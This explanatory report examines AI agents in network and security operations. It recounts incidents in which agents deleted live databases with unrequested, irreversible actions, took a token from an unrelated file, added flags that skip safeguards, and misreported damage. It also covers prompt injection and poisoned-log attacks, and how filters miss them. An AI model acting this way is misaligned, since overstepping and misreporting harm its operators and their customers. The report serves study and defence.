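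Meta uses language models more widely in network management. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Intent-Driven Network Management with Multi-Agent LLMs* that Meta's framework, Confucius, had been in operation for two years and supported more than 60 applications. Confucius breaks network tasks into interdependent steps, connects the models to Meta's existing tools, and uses both established validation methods and its own to prevent new faults. The paper's summary mentions built-in ways for people and models to work together, but not whether an engineer must approve each change. The number of applications doesn't show this either, since some might only answer questions about the network.

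*An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control* (Lin, Zhou and Yu, 2025), by three of the same researchers, describes a separate prototype for people without networking expertise. Users describe what they want in ordinary language. The agent asks about missing details, writes a configuration, has software verify it, and then shows it to the user for review and explicit approval. Users can say whether the agent has understood their request, but people who can't write a configuration are unlikely to notice a wrong route in one.

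Other organisations also separate the model from the software that makes changes. Veronese, Zhang and colleagues, some of them at the telecoms company Orange, propose a design for mobile networks in which language models interpret requests and a separate automation layer carries them out. Based on its own experiments, GÉANT (2026), which runs the network connecting Europe's research institutions, similarly recommends starting with a narrow task that is easy to understand, check and reverse, and getting approval before any change. In its tests, a model with 72 billion parameters did better than one with 120 billion. GÉANT suspects that following instructions reliably may matter more than size, but doesn't claim that this holds beyond its own tasks.

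The research literature has the same imbalance. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews work published up to August 2026 and finds fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which the model drafts a change, and controllers, verifiers and permission checks determine whether it takes effect.

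Approval adds little if the reviewer sees only the commands. IETF's *LLM4Net* (2026), a discussion draft and not an internet standard, lists among its open questions how to make human review a meaningful control rather than a formality. In the shop's case, an engineer who saw only the new route on A would have had no reason to reject it, because the mistake was visible only alongside B's routes. The engineer would have had a specific reason if a verifier had reported that packets for the database would loop between A and B.

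## Why do agents change the wrong thing?

The shop's network agent chose a bad route, but the router it was working on did need a new one. Agents on live systems have also deleted databases that had nothing to do with their task. People who discuss these accidents tend to blame the model, the instruction or the platform that carried out the request. Often more than one of these went wrong, and fixing one may not fix the others.

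### How an agent deleted PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday, April 24, 2026, an agent deleted PocketOS's live database, which was hosted by a provider called Railway. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which Crane, the founder of PocketOS, posted on X the next day. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, gives Railway's version and confirms the last two steps below.

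1. PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into login details that didn't match.
2. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a virtual disk on which Railway keeps a service's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it also allowed every other operation on the account.
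4. The agent sent Railway's API a single request, and Railway deleted the volume immediately. By Crane's count, this took nine seconds.

In simplified form, the request was:

```
token: (found in an unrelated file)
volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...")
```

Nothing in the request shows that the volume held the live database. A person who deleted it in Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the API deleted it immediately and without confirmation.

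Neither account explains why the agent used that identifier. The agent may have mistaken a production volume for a staging one, or the two environments may have shared a volume. If they shared one, an engineer who meant to change only staging could have done the same damage.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. He restored it and spent the day helping customers rebuild their reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

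Railway recovered the missing data on Sunday. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, got it back within 30 minutes of finding out. By then PocketOS had been without the data for about two days, so nearly all of the delay came before the restoration began. It isn't clear when Cooper found out. Crane writes that he alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion and quotes Cooper's reply, but later in the same post complains that Cooper hasn't responded publicly.

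### Where the accounts conflict

| Question | Crane's answer | Railway's answer |
|---|---|---|
| How did the agent get the token? | The agent found it | The customer's AI had been "granted" it |
| Could PocketOS have used a narrower token? | No, every token has full power | Yes, Railway offered tokens for a single workspace, project or environment |
| What happened to the backups? | They were on the same volume and went with it | They only looked unavailable, and Railway keeps other copies off site |

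The first disagreement is mostly about wording. Information Age reports that when critics told Crane he had given the agent too much access, he replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it". Cooper's word "granted" suggests a choice that PocketOS probably never made. But an agent that can read a developer's files can use any token stored in them, whether or not anyone meant it to.

On the second, both sides are partly right. Railway's *Public API* describes a project token that works in only one environment, so Crane was wrong that nobody could limit a token this way. But the account, workspace and project tokens differ in where they work, not in which operations they allow. Even if PocketOS had picked the narrowest type, a token for managing the live site's web addresses might still have been able to delete the live database. Abdelwahab also concedes that Railway's page for creating tokens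 didn't make the choice obvious.

The third answer changed after Crane's post. He had relied on Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. The recovery shows that usable copies existed somewhere, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full". Articles that still report a permanent loss are out of date. But Crane couldn't see or restore those copies himself, so they didn't help his customers on Saturday.

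Press reports also contain errors. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, says PocketOS ran the agent against live infrastructure. Crane says the task was in staging, and no published log shows which account is right. AI Incident Database's *Report 7311* (2026), a copy of a press article, dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25", but April 25 was a Saturday. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives April 24, which fits Crane's post. Leib calls Cursor a Railway product, but the two companies are separate.

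Railway has since changed its API to wait 48 hours before permanently deleting a volume, as the dashboard already did, according to its *Changelog #0288* (May 1, 2026). Abdelwahab adds that Railway also delays deleting the backups. But an owner who doesn't notice the deletion within 48 hours could still lose the data, and an account token can still do anything its owner can, so Abdelwahab's conclusion that the problem "can't happen moving forward" is too strong.

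Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's MCP server, which gives agents a fixed set of tools and keeps tokens off the developer's disk. This would help if the agent used only those tools. But PocketOS's agent bypassed the dashboard's safeguards by calling the API directly, and an agent with access to a token could bypass the MCP server the same way.

### Why the "confession" isn't evidence of the agent's reasons

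After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain its action. The agent replied that it had guessed a deletion in staging would affect only staging, hadn't checked whether the environments shared the volume, and had broken every principle it was given. Crane calls this a confession and treats it as proof of what went wrong.

The model read the conversation so far, including the deletion and Crane's question, and generated a reply that fit. It had no separate record of why it chose the deletion. Its explanation may be right, but it could have written an equally fluent one if the real cause had been different. Wording a question as if there had been a mistake also probably makes the model more likely to apologize.

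Parts of such a reply can still be useful. If an agent writes that it never looked up a volume, an engineer can check the harness's log for a lookup request, but the log can't confirm a motive. Any reasoning the model wrote before the request would be better evidence of motive, because the model had that text in its context when it chose what to do. Crane published the request and the later explanation but not the steps before the deletion.

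An agent can also be wrong about what it has done. In 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit damaged a user's database and reported deleting it. The user told Fortune (2025) that the report was wrong and that he should have challenged it. An engineer who relies on an agent's report of the damage may start the wrong recovery procedure.

The confession is also misleading about the rules. The rule it quotes at length forbids destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, so the rule's wording didn't cover deleting a volume through Railway's API, though an engineer would see that the same caution should apply.

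### Other accidental damage

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) describes a similar loss on July 28, 2026. A developer gave an agent running Claude Opus 5 access to the live Supabase database of a personal project and had it repair the database's structure. *What Happens When You Let an AI Touch Production* (2026), a post by the security company Secure.com, adds that the agent could run whatever commands it needed.

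The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing changes to a database's structure, and ran `migrate diff`, which compares two versions of that structure. To make the comparison, the command may need a "shadow" database, a disposable one that it can wipe and rebuild. The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow database's, and Prisma deleted all 22 tables. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. This account comes entirely from the developer's Reddit post, which other sites retold.

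People can make this mistake too. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, a post on Railway's forum, azarapersi describes running the same command, apparently by hand, and losing every table in a live database. The name "diff" suggests that the command only reads, but it erases whatever database it receives as the shadow. An agent that runs it on a live database is still wrong, but the tool makes the error easy to make and damaging.

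Tools designed for people can also mislead agents through their error messages. When a Prisma warning stops a command, the error message includes the option that skips the warning, such as `--force` or `--accept-data-loss`. According to Prisma, a person may stop and think at this point, but an agent trying to make the command succeed often adds the option. In one case Prisma cites, a request about a single field ended with 87 deleted tables because a settings file pointed to the live database. Specific error messages help an agent correct a rejected request, but they can also prompt it to bypass a safeguard.

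Agents have also done damage while trying to fix their own mistakes. Alexey Grigorev, founder of the education site DataTalks.Club, was using a Claude Code agent to build a second site on the same infrastructure. The agent accidentally created duplicate resources and, while trying to remove them, deleted DataTalks.Club's entire live database, according to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. AWS restored the data within a day.

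The causes of the December 2025 AWS outage involving Kiro are harder to establish. GeekWire reports that Amazon employees told the Financial Times the agent had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and that no customers had asked about it. It said that a misconfigured role had granted overly broad permissions, and argued that this could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or a manual change.

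Amazon's reply doesn't address whether Kiro chose the deletion. The permissions explain why the change was possible, but not why it would have seemed like a good idea. Gizmodo notes that a person could have made the same error, but in this case an AI agent did. Besides correcting the role, Amazon made a second person's review mandatory for access to live systems.

Amazon also denies the Financial Times's report of a second incident at AWS. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that this event happened elsewhere in Amazon. Amazon made a similar argument about later outages on its shopping site, saying that only one had involved AI tools and that the cause was a team's mistake that Amazon's own systems had allowed to spread too far. The Financial Times relied on unnamed employees and Amazon sells the agent, so neither account is conclusive without a published log.

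Nobody knows how many similar tasks agents have completed without damage, so these cases can't show how often such accidents happen. They are also a skewed sample, because wiped databases get more attention than correct repairs.

### What happens when an instruction is vague

The cases also can't show how much any one cause matters, because the model, the instruction and the platform were different each time. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, isolated the instruction. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 kinds of task, such as deleting an old code branch, rolling back a test release or silencing a known alert. The researchers based each one on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the behaviour of a real tool. They kept the system, the tools and the correct action the same and changed only the wording of the request, in three respects. For the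 online shop, the wordings might look like this:

| What varies | Levels | Clear or low-risk version | Vague or high-risk version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | 4 | "Delete the unused server" | "We should sort out the unused server" |
| Target | 4 | "checkout-test-3" | "the old one" |
| Blast radius | 2 | Only the test system uses it | Live services share it |

Combining the levels gives 32 versions of each task and 2,208 instructions in all. Each agent worked in an isolated container and could act without asking for confirmation. A program compared the state of the system before and after each run. A run was a safe success if the agent made only the intended change. It was an overstep if the agent changed the wrong object, did more than the task needed, or both. For example, deleting the right server with a command that also removed its neighbours would be an overstep.

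| Harness and model | Acted | Safe success | Overstepped | Overstepped, as a share of runs in which it acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 58% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 56% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 56% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 68% |

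The paper's abstract reports that 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which the agent made a change crossed a boundary. The share of all runs that crossed one was 27.0% to 46.3%. An operator who wants to know how often a vague request leads to damage needs the share of all runs, while one deciding whether to trust a change the agent has already made needs the share of runs with a change.

DeepSeek-v4 had the most safe successes and the most oversteps. When it acted, it overstepped about as often as most of the others, so it had more safe successes mainly because it acted more. A benchmark that counted only completed tasks would rank it first without showing the damage from its oversteps.

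The target mattered most. When the instruction named the exact object, 67.9% of the runs in which agents acted were safe successes. With the vaguest target, the figure was 8.6%. Agents did act less often as the target became vaguer, but only a little less, in 59.5% of runs instead of 70.9%. So out of 100 instructions with a named target, agents would handle about 48 safely and overstep on about 23. With the vaguest target, they would handle about 5 safely and overstep on about 54. (These averages lean toward DeepSeek-v4, which acted most often.)

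If several servers match "the old one", the instruction doesn't identify the target, and an engineer who guessed would often be wrong too. The agents' mistake was to guess instead of asking, so the 8.6% doesn't mean that they are bad at finding the right object. The results for named targets are in one way more worrying, because agents that acted still did more than the task required in 31.4% of those runs. Some of those instructions were vague about the intended action, which probably explains part of this.

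Vague intent had a smaller effect. Among runs in which agents acted, the share of safe successes fell from 50.9% with the clearest intent to 29.4% with the vaguest. An agent that knows exactly which server a request concerns can often work out what to do.

The blast radius described in the instruction made almost no difference. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it could spread to live services. When they acted, they succeeded safely in 42.4% and 43.0% of runs, respectively. An engineer would normally check more carefully before touching something that live services share. But only the wording changed between conditions, not the system, so agents that judged the risk from what they found in the container would have had no reason to behave differently. The result is therefore good evidence that a warning in the instruction does little, but weaker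 evidence that agents ignore danger they can see.

### Asking instead of guessing

Agents seldom refused outright. When they didn't act, they sometimes asked a question and sometimes stopped after a plan or a dry run, depending largely on the model. Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3% of runs in OpenCode and 44.5% in Claude Code, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7%.

The harness also affected how often the model asked. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 10.5% of its runs in OpenCode and 31.8% in Codex. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model a specific tool for it, and they recommend choosing a harness that does this.

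The paper's own results are a reason to be cautious about that advice. Switching the same model from OpenCode to Codex tripled the number of questions it asked, but the share of runs with an overstep stayed about the same (32.2% and 32.6%), and safe successes fell from 25.3% to 15.5%. The extra questions seem to have replaced correct actions and unfinished plans rather than bad guesses. This is a single comparison, and the two harnesses differ in other ways, but it suggests that operators should measure whether an agent asks at the right times as well as how often it asks.

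Agents asked more questions as the target became vaguer, but not consistently as the intent became vaguer. Ji and colleagues think this is because an ambiguous target leads to an obvious question, such as which of three servers the user means. A high blast radius doesn't leave a similar fact missing. A harness could require confirmation for any change to a shared system, however clear the request seems.

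### Why shared control planes did worst

The tasks covered nine areas of operations work. In seven of them, such as managing code branches or stored files, agents did more than the task needed in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs. They did so in 59.8% of runs for deployment and traffic control, and in 77.2% for infrastructure, capacity and monitoring. In these last two areas, only 16.6% and 12.6% of runs were safe successes.

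Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to shared control planes, where one setting governs many services. Suppose someone asks the shop's agent to silence a known alert from the test version of the checkout program. The agent adds a rule to the alerting service, which handles both the test system and the live shop. If the rule covers every alert containing the word "checkout", it also silences the live shop's checkout alerts, and engineers won't hear about the next checkout outage. By contrast, if an agent deletes the wrong code branch, the mistake usually affects only that branch.

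This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence about vague targets. The researchers studied vague targets by comparing different wordings of the same task, but here they compared different tasks, which may also differ in difficulty. They replaced some services that were too large to run in the containers, including Kubernetes, with imitations, and tasks in the two worst areas probably relied on these more. People can also disagree about how small a change to a shared setting should be, yet each task accepts only one answer. The paper is inconsistent about the size of the worst area, listing seven kinds of task in one place and three in another.

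The benchmark's overall rates probably don't carry over to a company's own agents. In a company, engineers could confirm or reject many of the changes, and an agent might learn from a ticket or a colleague which server is "the old one". Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are also small models, and a stronger one might ask more often or be more careful about scope.

Stronger models haven't solved the problem. Crane stresses that PocketOS was paying for what was then Anthropic's flagship model, and the Supabase deletion involved its successor, Opus 5. Incident-Arena tested models as recent as GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, and in about 15% of runs, agents changed a setting that the task didn't permit them to change.

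### Telling the causes apart

One way to separate the causes of an accident is to imagine changing one of them and ask whether the damage would still have happened. The table lists what is known about each case.

| Case | What the agent did | What the instruction left open | What the platform allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Deleted a volume, using a token from an unrelated file | Whether it could leave the staging task to fix a login problem | A token meant for web addresses could delete a volume at once |
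| Supabase project | Gave a live database's address as a disposable one | Which commands it could run | The tool wiped the database at that address |
| DataTalks.Club | Deleted the live database while removing duplicates | Unknown | Two sites shared the same infrastructure |
| AWS Cost Explorer | Reportedly chose to delete and recreate an environment | Unknown | A role had overly broad permissions, and no second person had to review the change |

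Ji and colleagues treat PocketOS as a case of vague instruction, because nothing in the instruction confined the agent to staging. This fits Crane's account poorly, because he hadn't asked the agent to delete any volume. Naming the target more precisely therefore couldn't have helped, though a rule against every kind of deletion might have. Every task in UnderSpecBench includes a request for some change, so the benchmark can't be used to measure how often agents make changes that nobody requested.

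If Crane has described the task correctly, the model made at least two errors of judgement. It chose an irreversible fix for a login problem, and it used a token that had nothing to do with its task. A careful engineer would have asked before doing either. The platform then allowed these errors to cause a two-day loss of data. The request would have failed if the token hadn't had permission to delete volumes. If the platform had delayed deletions by 48 hours, PocketOS could probably have undone this one as soon as somebody noticed.

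In the Supabase case, the model made a smaller error, putting the wrong address in a single command, which a person has also done. The instruction gave the agent a lot of freedom, but a more detailed one might not have mentioned the shadow database, since the developer may never have heard of it. The most dependable fix would have been for the platform to withhold the live database's password from the agent or make the tool refuse to wipe a database that contained data.

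A model can still be at fault when a platform fix would have prevented the damage. Amazon's reply comes close to denying this when it treats the misconfigured role as the whole explanation. Cooper makes the opposite mistake in describing a "rogue customer AI", which plays down the role of an API that deleted live data without a delay. Each company puts most of the blame on something other than the product it sells. Without seeing the engineers' instruction and the harness's log, outsiders can't tell how much of the AWS outage came from Kiro's judgement and how much from the instruction.

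An operator with its own logs can look for the cause by replaying the task on a copy of the system and changing one thing at a time. If the agent stops making the mistake when the request names the exact target, the wording was probably the main problem. If it still deletes the wrong volume after several clear requests, the fault lies more with the model or the harness. The operator should repeat each version many times, because the same model may delete the volume in one run and ask a question in the next.

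## What changes when an attacker is present?

Nobody was trying to deceive the agent that deleted PocketOS's database. In security work, an attacker may be hiding a break-in from the agent or trying to provoke it into shutting down healthy systems. Waiting is also risky, because an intruder can do more harm while the agent investigates.

### What a defensive agent can do

Security tools let programs take defensive actions through APIs. These are five common ones:

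| Action | Purpose | Cost of a mistake | How easily reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a machine | Stop an intruder from reaching other machines | Everything the machine was doing stops | One request reconnects it, but interrupted work may be lost |
| Disable an account | Make a stolen password useless | A person can't work, or a program that uses the account fails | Quickly, though some programs need a restart |
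| Block an address | Cut off a source of attacks | Everyone who shares the address loses access, perhaps including customers | Quickly, once somebody notices |
| Change a firewall rule | Close a route into the network | Legitimate traffic stops, or a new route opens for attackers | Easily if the agent recorded the old rule, but stolen data can't be recovered |
| Install a patch | Remove a known weakness | The new version may crash or work differently | Often with difficulty, and the old version still has the weakness |

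How much disruption an action causes depends heavily on its target. Isolating a laptop stops one employee's work, but the same API call on the online shop's checkout server stops every sale. In *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a proposed design for a security agent, the agent would write a script to undo each action it proposes. That would work well for a firewall rule, but a script can't bring back lost sales. It also can't recover an intruder's traces from a machine the agent has wiped and reinstalled, and investigators may need those traces to learn how the intruder got in.

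LimaCharlie sells an API-first platform for security work. According to the company's own account in *API-first is why AI works in some SOCs and stalls in others* (Luft, 2026), agents get the same API access as human analysts, so they can search logs, write detection rules and take action on machines. Only the permissions differ, and a customer can let an agent investigate without letting it make changes.

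Luft overstates the effect of these limits when he claims they mean the variability of AI "cannot affect operations". An agent allowed to isolate machines can still isolate the wrong one. Luft gives no figures for how often the agents are right. He also promotes their ability to work across hundreds of customers' systems at once, which could let the same error affect many customers before anyone notices.

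### Why most isolations could be mistakes

Suppose a company gets 10,000 security alerts a month, and 10 of them are real. An agent investigates each alert and isolates the machine if it classifies the alert as real. It catches 95% of the real ones and wrongly isolates the machine for 1% of the rest.

| | Real alerts | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10 | 9,990 |
| Agent isolates the machine | 9.5 | 99.9 |

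The agent judges 99% of alerts correctly, but about 91% of its isolations are mistakes. It isolates machines in response to 95% of real alerts and 1% of false alarms. Because real intrusions are so rare, the mistaken isolations outnumber the correct ones by about ten to one. An agent's accuracy is of little use to an operator who doesn't know the base rate, which is the share of alerts that are real.

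A second check can help a lot. If it confirms 90% of real cases and 10% of false ones, about 8.6 correct isolations and 10 mistaken ones remain. This assumes the two checks make unrelated errors. If half the false alarms come from a new backup program that copies files much as a thief would, the same log entries may mislead both checks, leaving about 55 mistaken isolations.

The second check also misses almost one more intrusion a month. If each mistaken isolation wastes two hours of work, the check saves about 180 hours a month. It adds more work than it saves if a missed intrusion takes up more than about 190 hours, as it easily could when recovery takes weeks. The company would do better to send an analyst the roughly 90 cases on which the checks disagree, about three a day.

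The agent could also start with a milder action, such as making the user log in again with a second proof of identity. At two minutes each, all 109 cases would take less than four hours of employees' time. The agent could then isolate only the machines that the second check confirmed. Isolating ten healthy machines by mistake would waste about 20 hours, compared with 200 hours for isolating all 100. A fresh login would stop many intruders who have only a stolen password, but not a malicious program already running on the machine.

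### What waiting costs

Mistaken isolations may still be justified if an intruder is moving quickly. In the example without a second check, the agent makes about 10.5 mistaken isolations for each correct one, and together these waste 21 hours of work. If isolating an infected laptop immediately prevents more harm than losing 21 hours of work would cause, the agent should isolate suspect laptops immediately, even though it will usually be wrong. It should have much better evidence before isolating the checkout server, because a mistake there could lose the shop an hour of sales.

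*What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) describes intrusions as spreading between machines in minutes. It also notes that companies already use fixed playbooks that isolate or reinstall a machine without human approval when an alert matches a known pattern. An agent therefore has to do better than both these playbooks and a slow human response.

In *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025), attackers on small simulated networks disrupted critical servers an average of 964 times per run when the defender only watched. A defender that restored machines by a simple rule reduced the average only to 837, while the best trained defender reduced it to 2. None of these defenders used a language model, and few companies would watch an attack without responding. But the results do show that acting quickly helps little if the actions are badly chosen.

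### How agents respond to simulated attacks

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four models on 40 simulated incidents each. In these incidents, an attacker stole login details by email, moved to other machines and tried to take data. The agent had 15 steps to investigate and respond, and it could isolate machines, block web domains and reset users' accounts.

| Model | Average step of first action | Incidents in which it acted | Incidents with a wrong action | Wrong action, as a share of incidents in which it acted |
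|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.1 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 9.0 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 | 8.6 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.6 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% |

Barnes considers Sonnet 4.5 better calibrated than GPT-5.2 because it waited longer and made mistakes in fewer incidents. But much of the difference is because Sonnet seldom acted. In the incidents where it did act, it took at least one wrong action 72% of the time.

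All the models identified the real threat when they acted, but they often also acted against something harmless. Only 38% to 54% of their containment actions came after they had looked up trustworthy evidence about the target. An operator could set the harness to block the agent from isolating a machine until it has retrieved such evidence.

Every incident in OpenSec involved a real attack, so the test doesn't show how often agents act on false alarms. Its error rates are per incident, not per alert, so they can't replace the 1% in the earlier example. The scoring didn't penalize an agent for letting the attacker continue, so an operator shouldn't choose an agent by its total score.

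*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) included false alarms in its simulation of a company with 200 employees and systems based on Google's published designs. Matching events against known attack patterns found 73% of attacks but produced 4,640 false alarms a day, far more than analysts could read. Canale therefore judged each detection system by how many attacks it found with no more than ten false alarms a day.

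A language model that screened alerts removed 90% of the false alarms, but it also dismissed 31% to 44% of the attacks. In the base-rate example, that would reduce the false alarms from 100 to 10 but keep the alerts for only five to seven of the real intrusions.

Canale got better results by limiting which alerts the model could dismiss. Fixed rules sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, and the model could dismiss others only if it was highly confident. In three simulated periods, the full system found 61% of attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day, and the model dismissed none of the 25 attacks it judged. In three new periods, the system found 57% of attacks, and the model dismissed four. The share found fell to 17% for kinds of attack that Canale hadn't used to tune the system.

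These results probably overstate the system's performance, because the simulated company logged everything and could link each event to a person or machine. On real login records from a single source, Canale's systems found the test intruders only once without exceeding the limit on false alarms.

*Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) also tested language models, using CAGE 4, a simulated network in which defenders lose points when users can't work or attackers do damage. KEEP, a defender trained by reinforcement learning, scored better than the language models and was about 104 times as fast. But teams of GPT-4o-mini agents needed less than ten seconds per step, which may be fast enough against an intruder who takes minutes to spread. Castro and colleagues ran each experiment only twice. They also used small models that are now old,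 so newer ones might do much better.

CAGE 4 scores are also a poor measure of how well a defender chooses its actions. Rice and colleagues audited the simulator and found that only 45.6% of KEEP's decisions to restore a machine were correct by KEEP's own criterion. Handwritten rules were correct 65.2% of the time and recovered more machines, but the version using them scored 333 points lower. Almost all of that gap arose because the simulator deducts a point for every restore order, even one it discards because the defender is busy. The two best-known defenders score around -191 and -131, so this penalty can easily outweigh real differences in skill.

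ITBench, the benchmark that counts a cleared alert as a repair, also includes security tasks, which mostly involve checking whether systems comply with security rules. Bilal and colleagues cite early results in which agents completed 25.2% of these tasks. This figure is weak evidence about whether agents can contain an intruder, because the models have since improved and checking compliance is quite different from stopping an attack.

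### Analysts working with AI

The evidence is more encouraging when a person makes the final decision. *ContextBuddy* (2025) tested an assistant that suggests which information to look at when investigating an alert. The assistant raised the accuracy of people who weren't security experts by 21.1% and cut their time by 24%. Experienced analysts may gain less, because they already know where to look.

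Incident summaries written by a model are riskier if nobody checks them. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a study of 18 analysts and 50 real incidents in which summaries written entirely by a model often left out critical details or contained errors. When analysts and the model worked together, the summaries took less effort and were easier to read.

Usage records suggest that analysts mostly want help with small tasks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes a ten-month study of 45 analysts at one organisation, who sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4. The most common topic was understanding a command (31%), followed by writing and editing text (22%). Only some of the analysts kept using GPT-4 regularly.

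The same survey notes that a randomised trial of Microsoft's Security Copilot found gains in speed and accuracy, though Microsoft ran the trial itself and didn't blind it. Together, these studies support giving analysts an assistant, but they don't show that the assistant could safely isolate machines on its own, since the analysts may have caught its mistakes.

### How outsiders can influence an agent

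An agent that investigates alerts has to read text written by outsiders. If a visitor enters something unexpected in an online shop's checkout form, the shop's software may copy it into an error log. Support tickets, emails, web addresses and failed login names also contain text chosen by outsiders. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text in such data, hoping the agent will treat it as an instruction. The attacker needs no password, since many systems record visitors' input automatically.

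Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) showed in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* that the planted text needn't look like an instruction. (AIOps means using AI for IT operations.) They tested two agent designs, with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on three test applications. The simulated attacker could use only the applications' public pages and knew nothing about the agent. The planted text gave a false explanation for a fault and suggested a "repair" that would weaken security, such as going back to a version with a known flaw.

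The attack led the agent to recommend or carry out the harmful repair in about 90% of 180 trials. The success rate was 96% with GPT-4o and 84% with GPT-4.1, so even newer models may resist better. Pasquini and colleagues also planted ordinary prompt injections, which gave the agent orders instead of explanations. None of these succeeded, and the agent often recognised them as malicious.

The applications had no real fault during these trials, so there was no true explanation for the agents to find instead of the planted one. An agent investigating a real outage might find better evidence and ignore the false explanation, but an attacker can try many times. The agents also made the false explanations more convincing by adding correct details about the system, such as the exact version of a program. An engineer reviewing the recommendation might take these details as a sign that the agent had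 investigated properly.

*Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data* (Schneier on Security, 2025) classifies feeding an agent false data as an input integrity attack, one that corrupts the information a system relies on. This term fits better than "prompt injection" because the agent follows its real instructions but is wrong about the facts.

Some models also follow planted commands. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) placed 32 attack texts in realistic cloud logs and records and had eight models investigate them, with five trials for each text. The test harness intercepted dangerous commands before they could run. When the agents had permission to fix problems, they tried to run the planted command in anywhere from 0% of trials (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 86.2% (Llama 3.3 70B).

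Recognising an attack didn't always stop an agent from doing something dangerous. Sonnet 4.6 never ran the planted command, but in 19.4% of trials it tried to run another command that Shah's test classed as dangerous. Gemini 2.5 Pro once removed a suspicious web address from a planted command, then tried to run the rest. Llama also attempted dangerous commands in 44% of trials with harmless logs, so an agent that treats every fix suggested in a log as an instruction can cause damage even without an attacker.

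An attacker can also use planted text to make a real attack look harmless. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) had GPT-4o-mini classify security logs, summarise them and recommend responses. When the model had no defences, planted text that falsely claimed authority made it label 68% of malicious entries as benign. Summaries were more vulnerable, and one kind of planted text succeeded in 96% of cases. The summaries left out the attack or played it down but rarely called it benign, so software that looks only for an explicit "benign" label would miss most of these failures. They tested one small model on artificial logs, so the rates may be quite different for current models.

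### Why limits protect better than filters

A filter is meant to keep harmful text away from the model. Shah tested filters from Microsoft and Google, along with an open-source one, on the 32 attack texts. None detected more than one, but they detected the same texts when Shah removed the surrounding log, which suggests that ordinary log entries disguise an attack. Shah reported the weakness to Google, which replied that its reward programme doesn't cover ways around the safety filters in its AI products.

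A false explanation is even harder to filter, because genuine logs also contain explanations of faults and suggested repairs. Recognising a false one requires a correct diagnosis of the fault, which is what the agent is trying to produce. Pasquini and colleagues' attack got past three existing defences against prompt injection, including products from Microsoft and Meta.

Reducing the success rate of attacks may not be enough either. Pandey and Bhujang's strongest defence lowered the average rate from 26.6% to 11.8%. If each attempt independently had an 11.8% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 72% of the time. But some kinds of attack never worked and others worked often, so an attacker who found an effective kind could do better.

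Pasquini and colleagues propose a stricter defence, AIOpsShield. Before the agent starts work, the software identifies which parts of the logs outsiders can write. It then replaces those parts with neutral labels, without checking whether the text is harmful, so a login name might become "User 12". When the researchers repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none succeeded, and the agents still did their ordinary work about as well. The defence can fail if the setup misses a place where outsiders' text appears, or if an attacker reaches the agent another way, such as through a malicious tool.

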